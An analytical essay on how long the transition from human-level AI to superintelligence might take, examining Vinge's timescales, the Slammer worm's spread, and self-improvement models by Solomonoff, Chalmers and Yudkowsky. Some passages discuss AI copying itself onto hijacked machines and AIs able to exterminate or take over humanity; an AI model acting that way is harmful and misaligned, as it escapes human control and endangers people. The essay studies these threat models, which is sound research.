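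Vinge's phrase "still-shorter" compares one interval with the one before, but he gave no length for the first, so the phrase doesn't tell us how long any improvement would take. His claim would be true even if the first improvement took ten years and the second took nine. He turned to evolution to argue that progress would be much faster than that.

### The comparison with evolution

An animal species adapts mostly by natural selection. If the winters get colder, the animals with thicker fur survive more often, and after many generations the whole species has a warm coat. Vinge described this as the world acting as its own simulator. A person can imagine being cold, work out in advance that wearing a bearskin would help, and go hunting for a bear.

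Vinge argued that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run "what if's" in their heads. Machines would run such simulations at much higher speeds. He concluded that the coming era would differ from the human past as radically as people differ from the lower animals.

This is a good argument that the rate of progress would rise. Somebody who can reject a bad idea without trying it can evaluate more ideas in a year, and engineers already use computers to reject bad bridge designs. It is harder to show that a higher rate of progress would make the transition short.

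The rise of humankind was very slow by human standards. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people with brains much like ours made stone tools that changed very little. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and steam-powered industry about 250 years ago. One could turn the analogy into a forecast by dividing these spans by how many times faster than people machines would think. Vinge gave no such number in this passage, and the result also depends on when one dates the start of humankind's rise.

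| Rise of humankind, counted from | Length so far | At 1,000 times the speed | At 1,000,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first modern humans | 300,000 years | 300 years | About 110 days |
| The first farms | 12,000 years | 12 years | About 4 days |
| Steam-powered industry | 250 years | 3 months | About 2 hours |

Vinge's analogy can support an estimate of three centuries or one of two hours, depending on the assumptions chosen. Both estimates also assume that everything people did in those years, including growing crops, would speed up as much as their thinking.

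Natural selection took some six million years to turn an apelike ancestor into people, and human thought could not speed up the process because there were no people yet. If the same pattern holds, people will make the first greater-than-human mind at a human pace, and the great acceleration will come afterwards. Vinge's analogy therefore fits the period after the transition better than the transition itself.

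Vinge's reply is that machines of human-level intelligence might help create superintelligence, and if they already thought much faster than people, the work would no longer move at a human pace. The strength of this reply depends on how much a mind gains from thinking faster, and Vinge himself had doubts about that.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster "weak superhumanity" and one that is better in kind "strong superhumanity". His example of a fast mind thinks a million times as fast as people do. In three weeks it would do about 57,000 years of human thinking, nearly five times as long as people have been farming.

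Vinge held that speed alone does not make a better mind. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and questioned whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours, but the mind would still be a dog's. Vinge allowed that the outcome might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

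He also expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out in a few weeks of outside time. He did not explain why, but he may have been thinking of a point he made later in the essay about immortality, that after a few thousand years a mind whose capacity never grows would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. A mind running at a million times human speed would experience three thousand years in about 26 hours.

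Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed is a problem for his own comparison with evolution. The step from natural selection to human thought was a change in kind, because natural selection can't imagine anything. In that comparison, though, he described machines as running the same simulations as people, only faster. That is what he called weak superhumanity, and if speed alone wouldn't give a dog human insight, it shouldn't be enough to make machines as different from people as people are from animals.

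To close this gap in his argument, Vinge would have to claim that fast minds of human quality could work out how to build better ones. This is plausible, since people can do research on minds and dogs cannot, and by the time human-level AI exists, people will have built at least one working mind. A machine as good as its builders and a million times as fast could do fifty years of AI research in about 26 minutes, if the research consisted only of thinking. But strong superhumanity might be as far beyond people as algebra is beyond dogs, in which case even 57,000 years might not be enough. Nobody can tell which of these is true.

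Vinge's claim that superhuman intelligence would follow "shortly thereafter" is therefore much easier to defend for weak superhumanity than for strong. If the hardware is available, a human-equivalent machine could be made faster within weeks. It might then do an enormous amount of work and still fail to understand something that the best living mathematician finds easy, so it would not necessarily be a superintelligence. Yet Vinge thought that considering strong superhumanity gives the best guesses about the world after the Singularity, and he complained that most speculation relied on the weak kind.

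Vinge guessed that strongly superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, and that they could copy pieces of themselves and merge them. With such copying, new machines would not each need the schooling that Good expected.

### The essay's expressions of time

Vinge mentions timescales throughout the essay, and people often quote the shortest ones without his hedges. These are the ones about the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence or what would follow it.

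| Expression | What Vinge applied it to | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| "Within thirty years" | Having the means to create superhuman intelligence | None in the abstract; "I believe" in the text |
| "Shortly after" | The end of the human era | None |
| "Shortly thereafter" | Beings more intelligent than a human-equivalent machine | "Little doubt", if human equivalence is possible |
| "Before 2005 or after 2030" | Dates outside his range for the event | "I'll be surprised" |
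| "On a still-shorter time scale" | The creation of still more intelligent entities | "There seems no reason why" not |
| "In the blink of an eye" | The throwing away of all previous rules | "Perhaps", and "from the human point of view" |
| "In the next century" | Developments once thought a million years off | "Likely" |
| "A matter of hours" | The major changes in a story by Greg Bear | Another author's picture |
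| "Faster than any technical revolution seen so far" | The arrival of the Singularity | "Probably" |
| "A month or two (or a day or two)" | The time after the arrival | Part of a question |
| "Twenty" years | His distance from these events, when he would prefer a thousand | "Sometimes I think" |

Vinge used "the blink of an eye" as a figure of speech and qualified it twice, with "perhaps" and with words about the human point of view. In a slightly changed version of the essay, he kept "perhaps" but dropped the words about the human point of view, along with the sentence on Bear's story.

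The phrase about the next century follows almost at once and allows a much slower transition. Fitting a million years of development into a hundred would mean a speed-up of ten thousand times. But if greater-than-human intelligence arrived in 2030, several decades of the century would still be left, so a transition of twenty years would easily fit this sentence.

Several years would also fit the claim about technical revolutions. The development of nuclear weapons was about as quick as any such revolution. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, a little over six and a half years later. A five-year transition would be faster.

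Vinge was asking what the world would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the Singularity had arrived, so the phrase is not an estimate of the transition time, although it looks like one. He answered that he had only analogies to offer, chiefly the rise of humankind, and that "we will be in the Post-Human era". He defined the Singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, so that era would begin on the first day whatever happened next. The two periods also differ by a factor of about thirty, which suggests that he was not trying to measure anything.

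Vinge expected the event to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. This resembles Good's idea of a critical size, and the language models of 2025 are evidence against both, because they were not catatonic.

But Vinge also expected years of warning. He predicted that automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs and that radical ideas would spread ever faster. He said such ideas had taken decades to reach the general culture when he began writing and took more like eighteen months by 1993, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. These predictions are compatible with a sudden last step that surprises researchers, but they make his picture less abrupt than Good's.

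### Intelligence amplification and Vinge's doubts

Vinge thought that intelligence amplification was very likely a much easier road to greater-than-human intelligence than AI. By this he meant making people more capable through better connections to computers and to one another. He argued that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, so building on a person ought to be easier than working out what a person is and making a machine that is all of that. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and office networks to make a group more effective than its members. He thought the Internet was moving fastest of all these projects and might bring about the Singularity before anything else. In his 2005 slides, he still listed intelligence amplification as a possible path, resulting from either interface research or biology.

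Reaching superintelligence by amplifying people would probably be slow. An amplified person still relies partly on a brain, which nobody can run a million times faster, and people have to learn to use each new tool. Vinge wrote in 1993 that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. If he was right, people had been living with a mild form of superhuman intelligence for 33 years by 2026, and it had not led to a runaway increase in intelligence.

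People with amplified intelligence might still shorten the later transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. If they built the human-level AI, they would be cleverer than the builders Vinge had in mind when he wrote "shortly thereafter", and might need less time to build the next machine. By Vinge's definition, the Singularity would already have happened, because it includes any greater-than-human intelligence.

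Vinge also took seriously the possibility that there would be no Singularity. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against the feasibility of thinking machines, and he called their arguments widely respected. If they were right, or if the brain really was ten billion times as powerful as the computers of 1992, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work that further improvement required. The world would have some very powerful hardware, but nothing would ever "wake up". The result would be a golden age and also an end of progress.

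Processor clock speeds stopped climbing in the mid-2000s, mainly because chips were getting too hot, but manufacturers kept increasing total computing power by running more processors at once. Engineers had evidently automated enough of the design work to continue. They were already using computers to design computers when Vinge wrote, and he mentioned such tools himself. Machines had therefore helped make better machines for decades, and the result was the steady curve on which he based his date. This shows that such a loop can run for a long time without exploding, but it does not test what would happen if machines did all the work, because people still did the hardest parts.

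By 2003 Vinge thought the essay had missed the strongest argument against the Singularity, which concerns software. People might build hardware as powerful as a brain but never manage to organise its parts to produce superhuman behaviour. He recommended watching progress in large software projects and in applying ideas from biology to massively parallel systems. Artificial neural networks belong to the second category, and by 2025 they had led to far more progress towards human-level AI than conventional software had.

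Vinge summed up the pessimistic case in a "semi-whimsical" law that the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under this law, each doubling of the hardware adds the same fixed amount to what the software can do, so if hardware doubles at a steady rate, software improves at a steady rate rather than explosively. Suppose that human-level software needs a million times the hardware of a very simple machine whose software effectiveness counts as zero. Software twice as effective would then need a million times more hardware again, which would take about forty years at one doubling every two years.

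## How Vinge came to speak of hours

The only mention of hours in Vinge's 1993 essay comes from Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", published in *Analog* in June 1983, though people often cite the essay for the prediction that superintelligence would arrive within hours of human-level AI. Vinge didn't say whether he found the story's scenario believable. By 2003 he was giving figures in hours himself, still citing the same story.

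### "Blood Music"

*“Blood Music”, by Greg Bear; Startide Rising, by David Brin*, a review on the blog From the Heart of Europe, describes the plot of Bear's story, which is about biology. A researcher named Vergil Ulam makes bacteria intelligent by using the ability of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, to process information. He shares his surname with the man who recorded the phrase "essential singularity", though Bear may not have intended the reference. Ulam puts the altered RNA into his own white blood cells, which start to change his body. His friend Edward Milligan kills him to stop the danger, but Ulam has already infected Milligan, who infects his wife. At the end, the new intelligences control the couple's bodies and are spreading into the rest of the human world.

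No computer becomes intelligent in this story. Bear expanded it into a novel in 1985, in which Ulam thinks of his cells as organic computers (Hawley, 2019, *Blood Music by Greg Bear*). But they are living cells, which affects their speed. A dividing cell builds its own hardware out of whatever food is around, and every person it reaches supplies trillions more cells to convert, whereas a program can run only on computers that somebody has already made. Nobody in the story builds a human-level AI, so it has no clear equivalent of the transition time.

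"A matter of hours" is also hard to match to the plot. In the novel, Ulam has been working on the cells for two years when his employer finds out and fires him. He injects himself before leaving the building. Two weeks later he is still looking for a laboratory, and it is too late to get the cells out. They begin to speak to him only after that. The short story ends with the intelligences just starting on the rest of humanity, so the phrase probably describes, at most, the last and most infectious stage.

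Vinge used the story to illustrate three different lengths of time: "a matter of hours" in 1993, "a few hundred hours" in his notes of 2003, and "perhaps less than 100 hours" in a talk in 2005. The story was his example of something very fast, and the exact number does not seem to have mattered to him.

### Vinge's own figures

The earliest figure comes from a talk Vinge gave to a computing society in San Diego in February 1995, as reported in Broderick's *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001). The next is in the 2003 notes, where Vinge first defined a hard takeoff. Two sets of slides followed in 2005. Vinge prepared one in April for USENIX, an association of people who build and run computer systems, and the other in September for the Accelerating Change conference. The Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007) records his answer to a question from the host after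 a lecture. The last figure is from the June 2008 essay, in the passage reproduced in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*.

| Date | Vinge's words | In hours | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1995 | "Five months after that" | About 3,650 | From the first success to whatever comes next, as part of a question |
| 2003 | "Just a few hundred hours" | Perhaps 200 to 400 | The transition to superhuman control |
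| April 2005 | "A few days (or a few hours!)" | A few to about 100 | The transition into the Singularity |
| September 2005 | "Perhaps less than 100 hours" | Under 100 | The transition through the Singularity |
| February 2007 | "About four hours" | 4 | The time when AIs could exterminate people but would not yet be wise enough to keep them |
| June 2008 | "In just a matter of hours" | A few | From a successful experiment to a transformed world |

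The figures get shorter over the years, but they cover different intervals and two of them are hardly estimates at all, so the change is not a forecaster revising an estimate.

In 1995, Vinge spoke of five months while discussing Penrose's view that the brain relies on unknown physics. He replied that if Penrose was right, engineers could master that physics too, perhaps with extra decades of research. To Vinge, what mattered was what people, or "it", would build five months after they succeeded. He was inviting the audience to imagine a date shortly after human-level AI, but he did not say that superintelligence would exist by then.

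Broderick's own answer was that a human-level machine that takes charge of its own development, doubling its speed and storage every eighteen months "or much faster", would become superhuman very quickly by historical standards. With a doubling every eighteen months, the machine would be only about 20% faster after five months, and it would need fifteen years to become a thousand times faster. That rate gives a soft takeoff, and a hard one would require the "much faster" doubling.

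In 2007, Vinge said he was not convinced that AIs would exterminate humanity, because wise ones would keep people as a backup, since human minds can work without massive connectivity. The host asked how long AIs would be clever enough to kill everybody but not yet wise enough to refrain, and Vinge answered "four hours." The answer sounds like a joke, and even if he meant it, those four hours of danger could fall within a transition that took twenty years.

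Vinge spoke of the transition taking hours or days only in his statements of 2003, 2005 and 2008. In the 2003 notes he gave one hint of the speed-up he had in mind, writing that the last few hours of the arms race he feared most might contain the equivalent of decades of human espionage. Twenty years in five hours, for example, would be a speed-up of about 35,000 times. But this describes what machines that were already very fast might do at the end of the race, so it doesn't explain how they became so fast.

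In April 2005 Vinge put his figures on a slide about software after the Singularity. He compared himself to a tadpole speculating on wetlands management, and wrote that such speculation goes beyond futurology into fantasy. The Singularity was one of four futures he had chosen for the talk to mark out extremes, and he began by telling his audience not to believe any single grand projection. A hard takeoff sounded to him "tailor made for nightmares", while a soft one might leave time to create good feeling with the new entities.

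By September he had added that a hard takeoff might come "without obvious precursors". This claim is separate from the one about duration, since a four-day transition could still follow ten years of unmistakable signs, as Vinge had expected in 1993. Without such signs, people would have only those four days to respond.

People also credit Vinge with an answer to the question of whether computers will ever be as smart as humans: yes, "but only briefly". The line is not in the 1993 essay or either set of slides from 2005, so it can't show what he meant in those texts. It makes the same claim as "shortly thereafter" and is just as vague, because even three years at human level would be brief by the standards of human history.

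### How firmly he held the view

Vinge's slides from September 2005 are the closest he came to predicting a hard takeoff. One line reads "Reasons for granting plausibility -- even likelihood -- to the hard takeoff scenario", but the slides list no reasons under it. He may well have given them aloud. He also listed fewer references for the hard takeoff than for the soft one. Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" is the only reference for the hard takeoff, while those for the soft takeoff are two works of non-fiction, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and by Moravec, and a novel by Charles Stross.

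Vinge titled the next slide "Hard takeoff as a Very Bad Thing" and sketched three ways it could happen: as a side effect of some innocent experiment, as a marketing coup that nobody quite intended, or as the chaotic climax of an arms race. He wrote that there were lots of fun stories in this, but probably few that anyone would want to be part of.

Vinge based his hope for a soft takeoff on intelligence amplification, which thousands of researchers were already working on, many without ever thinking about the Singularity. If it made them more capable, they might keep up with events as the runaway approached. He conceded that this might not slow the transition at all, but it could still give people some thoughtful control over what was happening. The Internet might bring very large numbers of people into the work.

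This hope is weaker than it first appears, because if a transition lasts less than 100 hours, the amplification has to come before it begins. Vinge also passed on an objection from a friend, Mike Gannis, who feared amplified humans more than machines because people carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" from evolution, while designers could make a machine from scratch without it. Vinge thought this was a valid point. He proposed encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military research, and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible.

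In February 2007 Vinge gave a lecture on the possibility that he was wrong about the Singularity. In his notes, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he still called it the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. But he now used the term to mean the arrival of creatures that surpass humans in "every intellectual and creative dimension". This is much closer to superintelligence than the greater-than-human intelligence he described in 1993, and would presumably take longer to reach.

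The cause would be the software problem from his 2003 notes. Some projects collapse so badly that no amount of money can disguise the failure. Demand for better hardware then falls because nobody can use it, and manufacturers slow down even though physics would let them continue. In 2040, elderly nerds in old people's homes ask where the Singularity is. Vinge described three possible futures after this "Age of Failed Dreams": a return to nuclear confrontation, a long golden age, and a cycle of disasters and recoveries. He found the cycle much more plausible than the golden age.

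None of the three scenarios has human-level AI arriving and then taking thirty years to become superintelligence. The lecture shows that Vinge had real doubts about whether the Singularity would happen and was willing to work them out in detail, but not that he had become less inclined to expect a fast one.

### The two grounds of 2008

The essay in *IEEE Spectrum*, in which a research group's experiment transforms the world within hours, finally gave reasons. In the passage on Gizmodo, Vinge based the possibility of a hard takeoff on the speed of malicious software, such as the Slammer worm, and on the rise of humans among the animals, the analogy from his 1993 essay. Gizmodo's writer introduced the passage as saying that the Singularity will probably be a hard takeoff, but in the quoted words Vinge argues only that one is possible.

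In this scene, one experiment works, and its product is apparently already powerful enough to change the world, without a chain of machines designing better machines. If so, the machine may have skipped human level, and the hours are the time it takes to spread and act. Vinge likewise applied the analogy with early humans to systems that are already as far beyond people as people were beyond other animals.

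A reasonable comparison for the spreading is a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without anyone's help. The Slammer worm appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 and entered computers through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed the outbreak from network records in *Inside the Slammer Worm*.

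The whole program was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data. An infected machine sent copies to random addresses and never waited for an answer. Early in the outbreak, each machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second. The Internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and at least 75,000 of them, or about one in 57,000, belonged to vulnerable machines. At that rate, an infected machine would find a new victim about every 14 seconds. Since each victim immediately started doing the same, the number of infected machines should have doubled about every ten seconds. CAIDA (2003), an Internet measurement group, put the actual figure at 8.5 seconds.

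Going from one machine to 75,000 takes just over sixteen doublings, or about two and a quarter minutes at 8.5 seconds each. Slammer could not keep up this pace. As it spread, more of its attempts landed on machines it had already infected. After about three minutes, its copies were making more than 55 million attempts a second in total, clogging the network they spread through. The worm still infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

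People were far too slow to stop Slammer. Many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but even the first blocks came long after it had reached almost every machine it could. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone put cash machines out of action and led to cancelled flights. The comparison supports Vinge on this point, because it shows that something harmful can cross the world's computers before anyone understands what it is.

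But all those 75,000 copies were the same program. Moore and colleagues found two mistakes in the routine that chose the random addresses, so each copy could reach only part of the Internet. Every copy had both mistakes and none could correct them, so the worm's author would have had to write any improved version.

Slammer spread in minutes, but people had taken months to find a flaw and produce a faster design. A security researcher discovered the flaw in July 2002, about six months before the worm appeared, and Microsoft released a repair before the flaw became public. An earlier worm, Code Red, had infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, doubling every 37 minutes. It spread more slowly than Slammer mainly because it waited for replies. Slammer's doubling time was about 260 times shorter, but the faster design came from a human programmer and arrived eighteen months later.

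Vinge has a good reply, which is that once a design works, most of the remaining work may be copying it. A human expert takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, while a trained program can be copied with all its knowledge. If a laboratory has one machine that can do the work of a capable researcher, and there is enough idle hardware, it could soon have a million. Vinge had reason to expect idle hardware because he thought the software would arrive late. A program that could write its own worms might also take over other people's machines, so nobody would have to buy more.

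The copying would be slower than Slammer's. A neural network with a trillion parameters, the numbers in which it stores what it has learned, fills a terabyte at one byte per parameter. That is about two and a half billion times the size of Slammer's packet. Sending it over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes 22 hours. If every copy then sends out another at the same rate, reaching a million copies takes twenty doublings, or about 440 hours. Connections a hundred times faster would cut that to about four and a half hours. So copying alone could account for either "a few hundred hours" or "a matter of hours".

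This assumes that a million suitable computers are available. Slammer could infect any unpatched database server, while a large neural network needs a lot of memory and fast processors. Copies also slow one another down once they share a limited resource, as Slammer's did after three minutes.

A million copies of a capable researcher would be a larger workforce than any laboratory has ever had, and they could try many ideas at once, but each would be only as clever as the original. To reach superintelligence in hours, they would also have to design, build and test something better in hours, and how fast Slammer spread is no evidence that they could.

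## How long a chain of redesigns would take

If machines can design better machines, a chain of redesigns could lead from human level to superintelligence in a week or in a thousand years. Estimating the time requires three numbers: the length of the first cycle, in which a machine designs, builds and tests a better successor; the gain per cycle; and the rate at which the length of the cycles changes as the machines improve. Good gave none of these, and Vinge wrote only of a "still-shorter time scale", which implies that the cycles get shorter but doesn't give a rate.

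Other writers have since proposed numbers. Some simple arithmetic shows which ones a hard takeoff would need.

### Cycles that keep getting shorter

Suppose the first cycle takes a time T, and every later cycle takes a fixed fraction r of the one before. If r is less than 1, even an endless chain of cycles has a finite length:

T + Tr + Tr² + … = T / (1 − r)

If the first cycle takes 18 months and r = 0.5, the cycles last 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, for a total of three years. This example comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Computing speeds had been doubling about every 18 months with human researchers doing the work. If the researchers ran on the computers, they would still need 18 months of their own time for each doubling, but every doubling would make them work twice as fast. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called this extrapolation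 naive and did not offer it as an estimate.

The total time depends heavily on r. If each cycle takes nine-tenths as long as the one before, the same 18-month first cycle leads to a total of 15 years.

| First cycle | Each later cycle, compared with the one before | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Half as long | 3 years |
| 18 months | Nine-tenths as long | 15 years |
| 50 hours | Half as long | 100 hours |
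| 10 hours | Nine-tenths as long | 100 hours |

A chain of redesigns cannot be shorter than its first cycle, so later acceleration cannot make up for a slow start. If each cycle took half as long as the one before, the first human-level machine would have to produce a better successor in about two days to meet Vinge's "perhaps less than 100 hours", and it would have to do so without the benefit of any earlier improvement.

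Vinge could reply that the chain may start before AI reaches human level. Chalmers points out that a machine well below that level might begin it, if it were good enough at improving itself. In the three-year example, the first eight cycles take up all but about 100 hours of the three years. If human-level AI arrived at the end of the eighth, the remaining cycles would fit into Vinge's 100 hours. But people would already have seen eight generations of improving machines over almost three years, so the transition would be as short as a hard takeoff without being a surprise.

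### The gain per cycle and the shortest possible cycle

The formula gives the length of the chain but not how much the machines improve. A thousandfold improvement takes ten cycles if each machine is twice as good as its designer, and 73 if each is only 10% better.

Chalmers gives an example that combines gains in speed and intelligence. A machine takes two years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and each successor does the same in two years of its own time. The cycles then last two years, one year, six months and so on, and an infinite number of them fit into four years. He suggests a hundredfold increase in intelligence as one possible standard for superintelligence. At 10% a cycle, reaching it takes 49 cycles, the last of which would take less than a millionth of a second. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the process at some point.

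The total time depends on how short the cycles can get. If the machines get about a thousand times faster and then no faster, every later cycle takes 17 hours, and the hundredfold increase arrives after about four years and one month, hardly later than if they had kept getting faster. If instead no cycle can be shorter than three months, because somebody has to build and test the new machine, the same 49 cycles take 15 years.

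If each cycle takes at least three months, a hard takeoff that needs more than one cycle is impossible. Ten cycles would take at least two and a half years, however intelligent the machines became. In the example where the first cycle takes 18 months and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, down to the three-month minimum, ten cycles would take nearly four and a half years.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of a cycle the "generation time" and treats it as a neglected part of the problem. Its main mathematical result is that growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, no matter how large the improvements get. Growth with a fixed generation time can still be fast, since ten doublings at ten hours each would take only 100 hours.

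### When better machines improve faster

Improvement may also come continuously, without separate generations. A common model for this is

dI/dt = c·I^k

Here I is intelligence, with human level set at 1, and dI/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant c is the pace at which a human-level machine improves. The exponent k measures how strongly a gain in intelligence speeds up further improvement. If k is 1, a machine that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, so each doubling takes the same time, and if k is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. If k is below 1, the machines still improve, but each doubling takes longer because the problems get harder more quickly than the machines get better at solving them.

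With c at 0.7 a year, small differences in k lead to very different futures.

| k | First doubling | Doubling from 500 to 1,000 | Total time from 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 months | 2 weeks | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 9.9 years |
| 0.5 | 14 months | 26 years | 87 years |

Someone who timed only the first doubling would get 10, 12 or 14 months. With any error in that measurement, they could not tell whether the remaining doublings would take two years or most of a century.

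None of these cases is a hard takeoff. To reach 1,000 within 100 hours at k = 1.5, c would have to be about 240 times as large, and the first machine would have to double its intelligence in 30 hours. Both the continuous model and the chain of cycles therefore imply that a transition lasting hours has to be very fast from the beginning.

When k is above 1, the equation makes I infinite after a finite time, which is 2.9 years when k is 1.5. Some economists have rejected such equations because nobody can have infinite knowledge. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, thought this was too hasty. A model can fit well for years and then fail because of something it leaves out, and an infinity is a sign that some new factor must take over before that date. He also described a logistic curve, on which growth looks exponential at first and then levels off below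 a ceiling. If the ceiling is only a little above human level, growth will stop before superintelligence, however fast it is at first.

The figure of 1,000 is harder to interpret than the dates because "1,000 times as intelligent" has no agreed meaning. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so someone with a score of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with 70. Chalmers notes that for almost any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is another on which it doesn't. If one point stands for each doubling, for example, the machine in the middle row of the table gains about one point a year, which is steady growth rather than an explosion, even though the same machines arrive on the same days. A safer question is how long it would take to build a machine that can do some particular thing, such as outperform the best mathematicians.

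Many recent models avoid the difficulty by measuring efficiency, meaning how much research an AI can do with a given amount of computing power. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, because a thousandfold gain brings a thousand times as much work of the same quality. In these models, k equals 1 + λ − β. λ is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and lower if they get in one another's way. The faster new ideas become hard to find, the higher β is. Growth is explosive only if λ is larger than β. Nobody can determine whether it is by thinking about Good's argument, because the answer depends on how research works.

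### Solomonoff's twenty years

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning from data, had estimated how long the transition would take much earlier, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He began with a machine that could solve problems about as well as one person in fields such as mathematics and science. He thought it would take not much more than ten years to build ten thousand copies, enough to match the world's computer scientists, because the cost of computing was halving about every four years and the first copies would help build the rest.

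He then asked what would happen once machines made up a growing part of the research community. He used two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In these equations, c is the size of the community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on new machines. In the first equation, that spending enlarges the community, and it adds more researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing power per dollar grows faster as the community gets larger. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of the original size would halve the cost of computing every four years, and one twice as large would halve it every two.

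In Solomonoff's equations, the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. He preferred the middle case. He estimated that by about 2025 machines equal to the whole human community would cost $100 million, so an R of 0.1 meant spending $10 million a year. He warned that infinities in science usually show that the equations no longer hold, and claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

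Adding the ten years of copying brings the total to a little over twenty years from one human-level machine to a research community a hundred times the size of today's. Solomonoff's model therefore supports a transition lasting decades. He still expected it to be a shock, since a community that large might produce a century's worth of inventions in a year.

In Solomonoff's middle case, the community takes more than five of the 11 years to double for the first time, and only the last six weeks to grow from 100 times its original size to infinity. Those six weeks alone would look something like a hard takeoff, but Solomonoff trusted that part of the curve least.

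His budget now looks very small. With $100 billion a year instead of $10 million, his equations reach infinity in about two months. Getting there in 100 hours would take about $22 trillion a year. The equations also assume that computers arrive as soon as someone pays for them and that nobody has to build a factory to make the next kind. These assumptions cause little error at his level of spending, but the two-month result depends mostly on them.

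Solomonoff was counting researchers, and a hundred times as many researchers would not necessarily amount to a superintelligence. He addressed this in an afterthought, noting that scientists cooperate mostly by talking, which is slow and leaves out much of what they know, while the parts of one large machine could share everything. He therefore expected a machine with many times a person's capacity to be worth far more than the same number of separate people. In that case, his estimate of the hardware needed to match the community was too high, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. He also thought he might have underestimated the cost of matching a single brain by a factor of three to ten, so the two corrections would partly cancel.

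### Are more intelligent machines better designers?

Chalmers wanted to find out what the argument for an intelligence explosion assumes, including what it assumes about timing. He added a third term, "AI++", for a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises: there will be human-level AI before long, AI+ will follow soon after, and AI++ will follow soon after that.

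Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, and mentioned that some people would say days for the last one. But he chose to defend decades for each of the two later steps, so his argument would succeed even if the transition took fifty years. In *When Is "Soon"?*, the economist Robin Hanson contrasted Chalmers's "within centuries" with Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a machine in a basement takes a weekend to become powerful enough to take over the world. People who agree that there will be an intelligence explosion can have in mind periods that differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

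When Chalmers set out the last step in detail, he left out time. He argued that if each machine can create one that is more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed amount, enough steps will lead to AI++. To conclude that this would happen "soon after", he had to add the premise that the machines will run on hardware much faster than a brain. This premise is reasonable, but faster hardware shortens only the thinking part of each cycle.

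Chalmers's argument depends most on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence leads to at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, its own successor can be 10% more intelligent again. Chalmers thought the best way to resist his argument was to deny this thesis. If the gains instead halved with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines would be only about 21% more intelligent than the first designer even after infinitely many generations, which isn't superintelligence on any reasonable measure.

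In support of the thesis, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that the difference in ability between them is fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. This shows that a little more intelligence can make a large difference to what somebody designs, but not that the thing designed will be more intelligent than its designer. Turing's computers were not more intelligent than Turing.

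In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper. He was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it. One commentator, the computer scientist Drew McDermott, had objected that a series of ever smaller gains would approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions required every gain to be at least a certain size. That makes the argument valid, but McDermott's doubt then applies to the premise that gains of that size will continue.

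Chalmers also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. It defines a "superteacher" as someone who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a teaching explosion would follow. Teachers have trained other teachers for thousands of years without such an explosion. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the limits of the human brain would eventually stop the process. A machine designer can change the brain, so the parody does not refute Good's argument. But it has the same form as Good's paragraph, so that form alone can't show that an explosion will follow.

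Chalmers thought that even if intelligence stopped increasing, greater speed and numbers might have much of the same effect. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of brilliant people did in five years on the Manhattan Project.

### The wait before gains can be reinvested

Yudkowsky's analysis is the most favourable to Vinge's timescale of hours. He asked how much a machine gains when it uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence, and treated how long it must wait before it can use the gain as a separate question.

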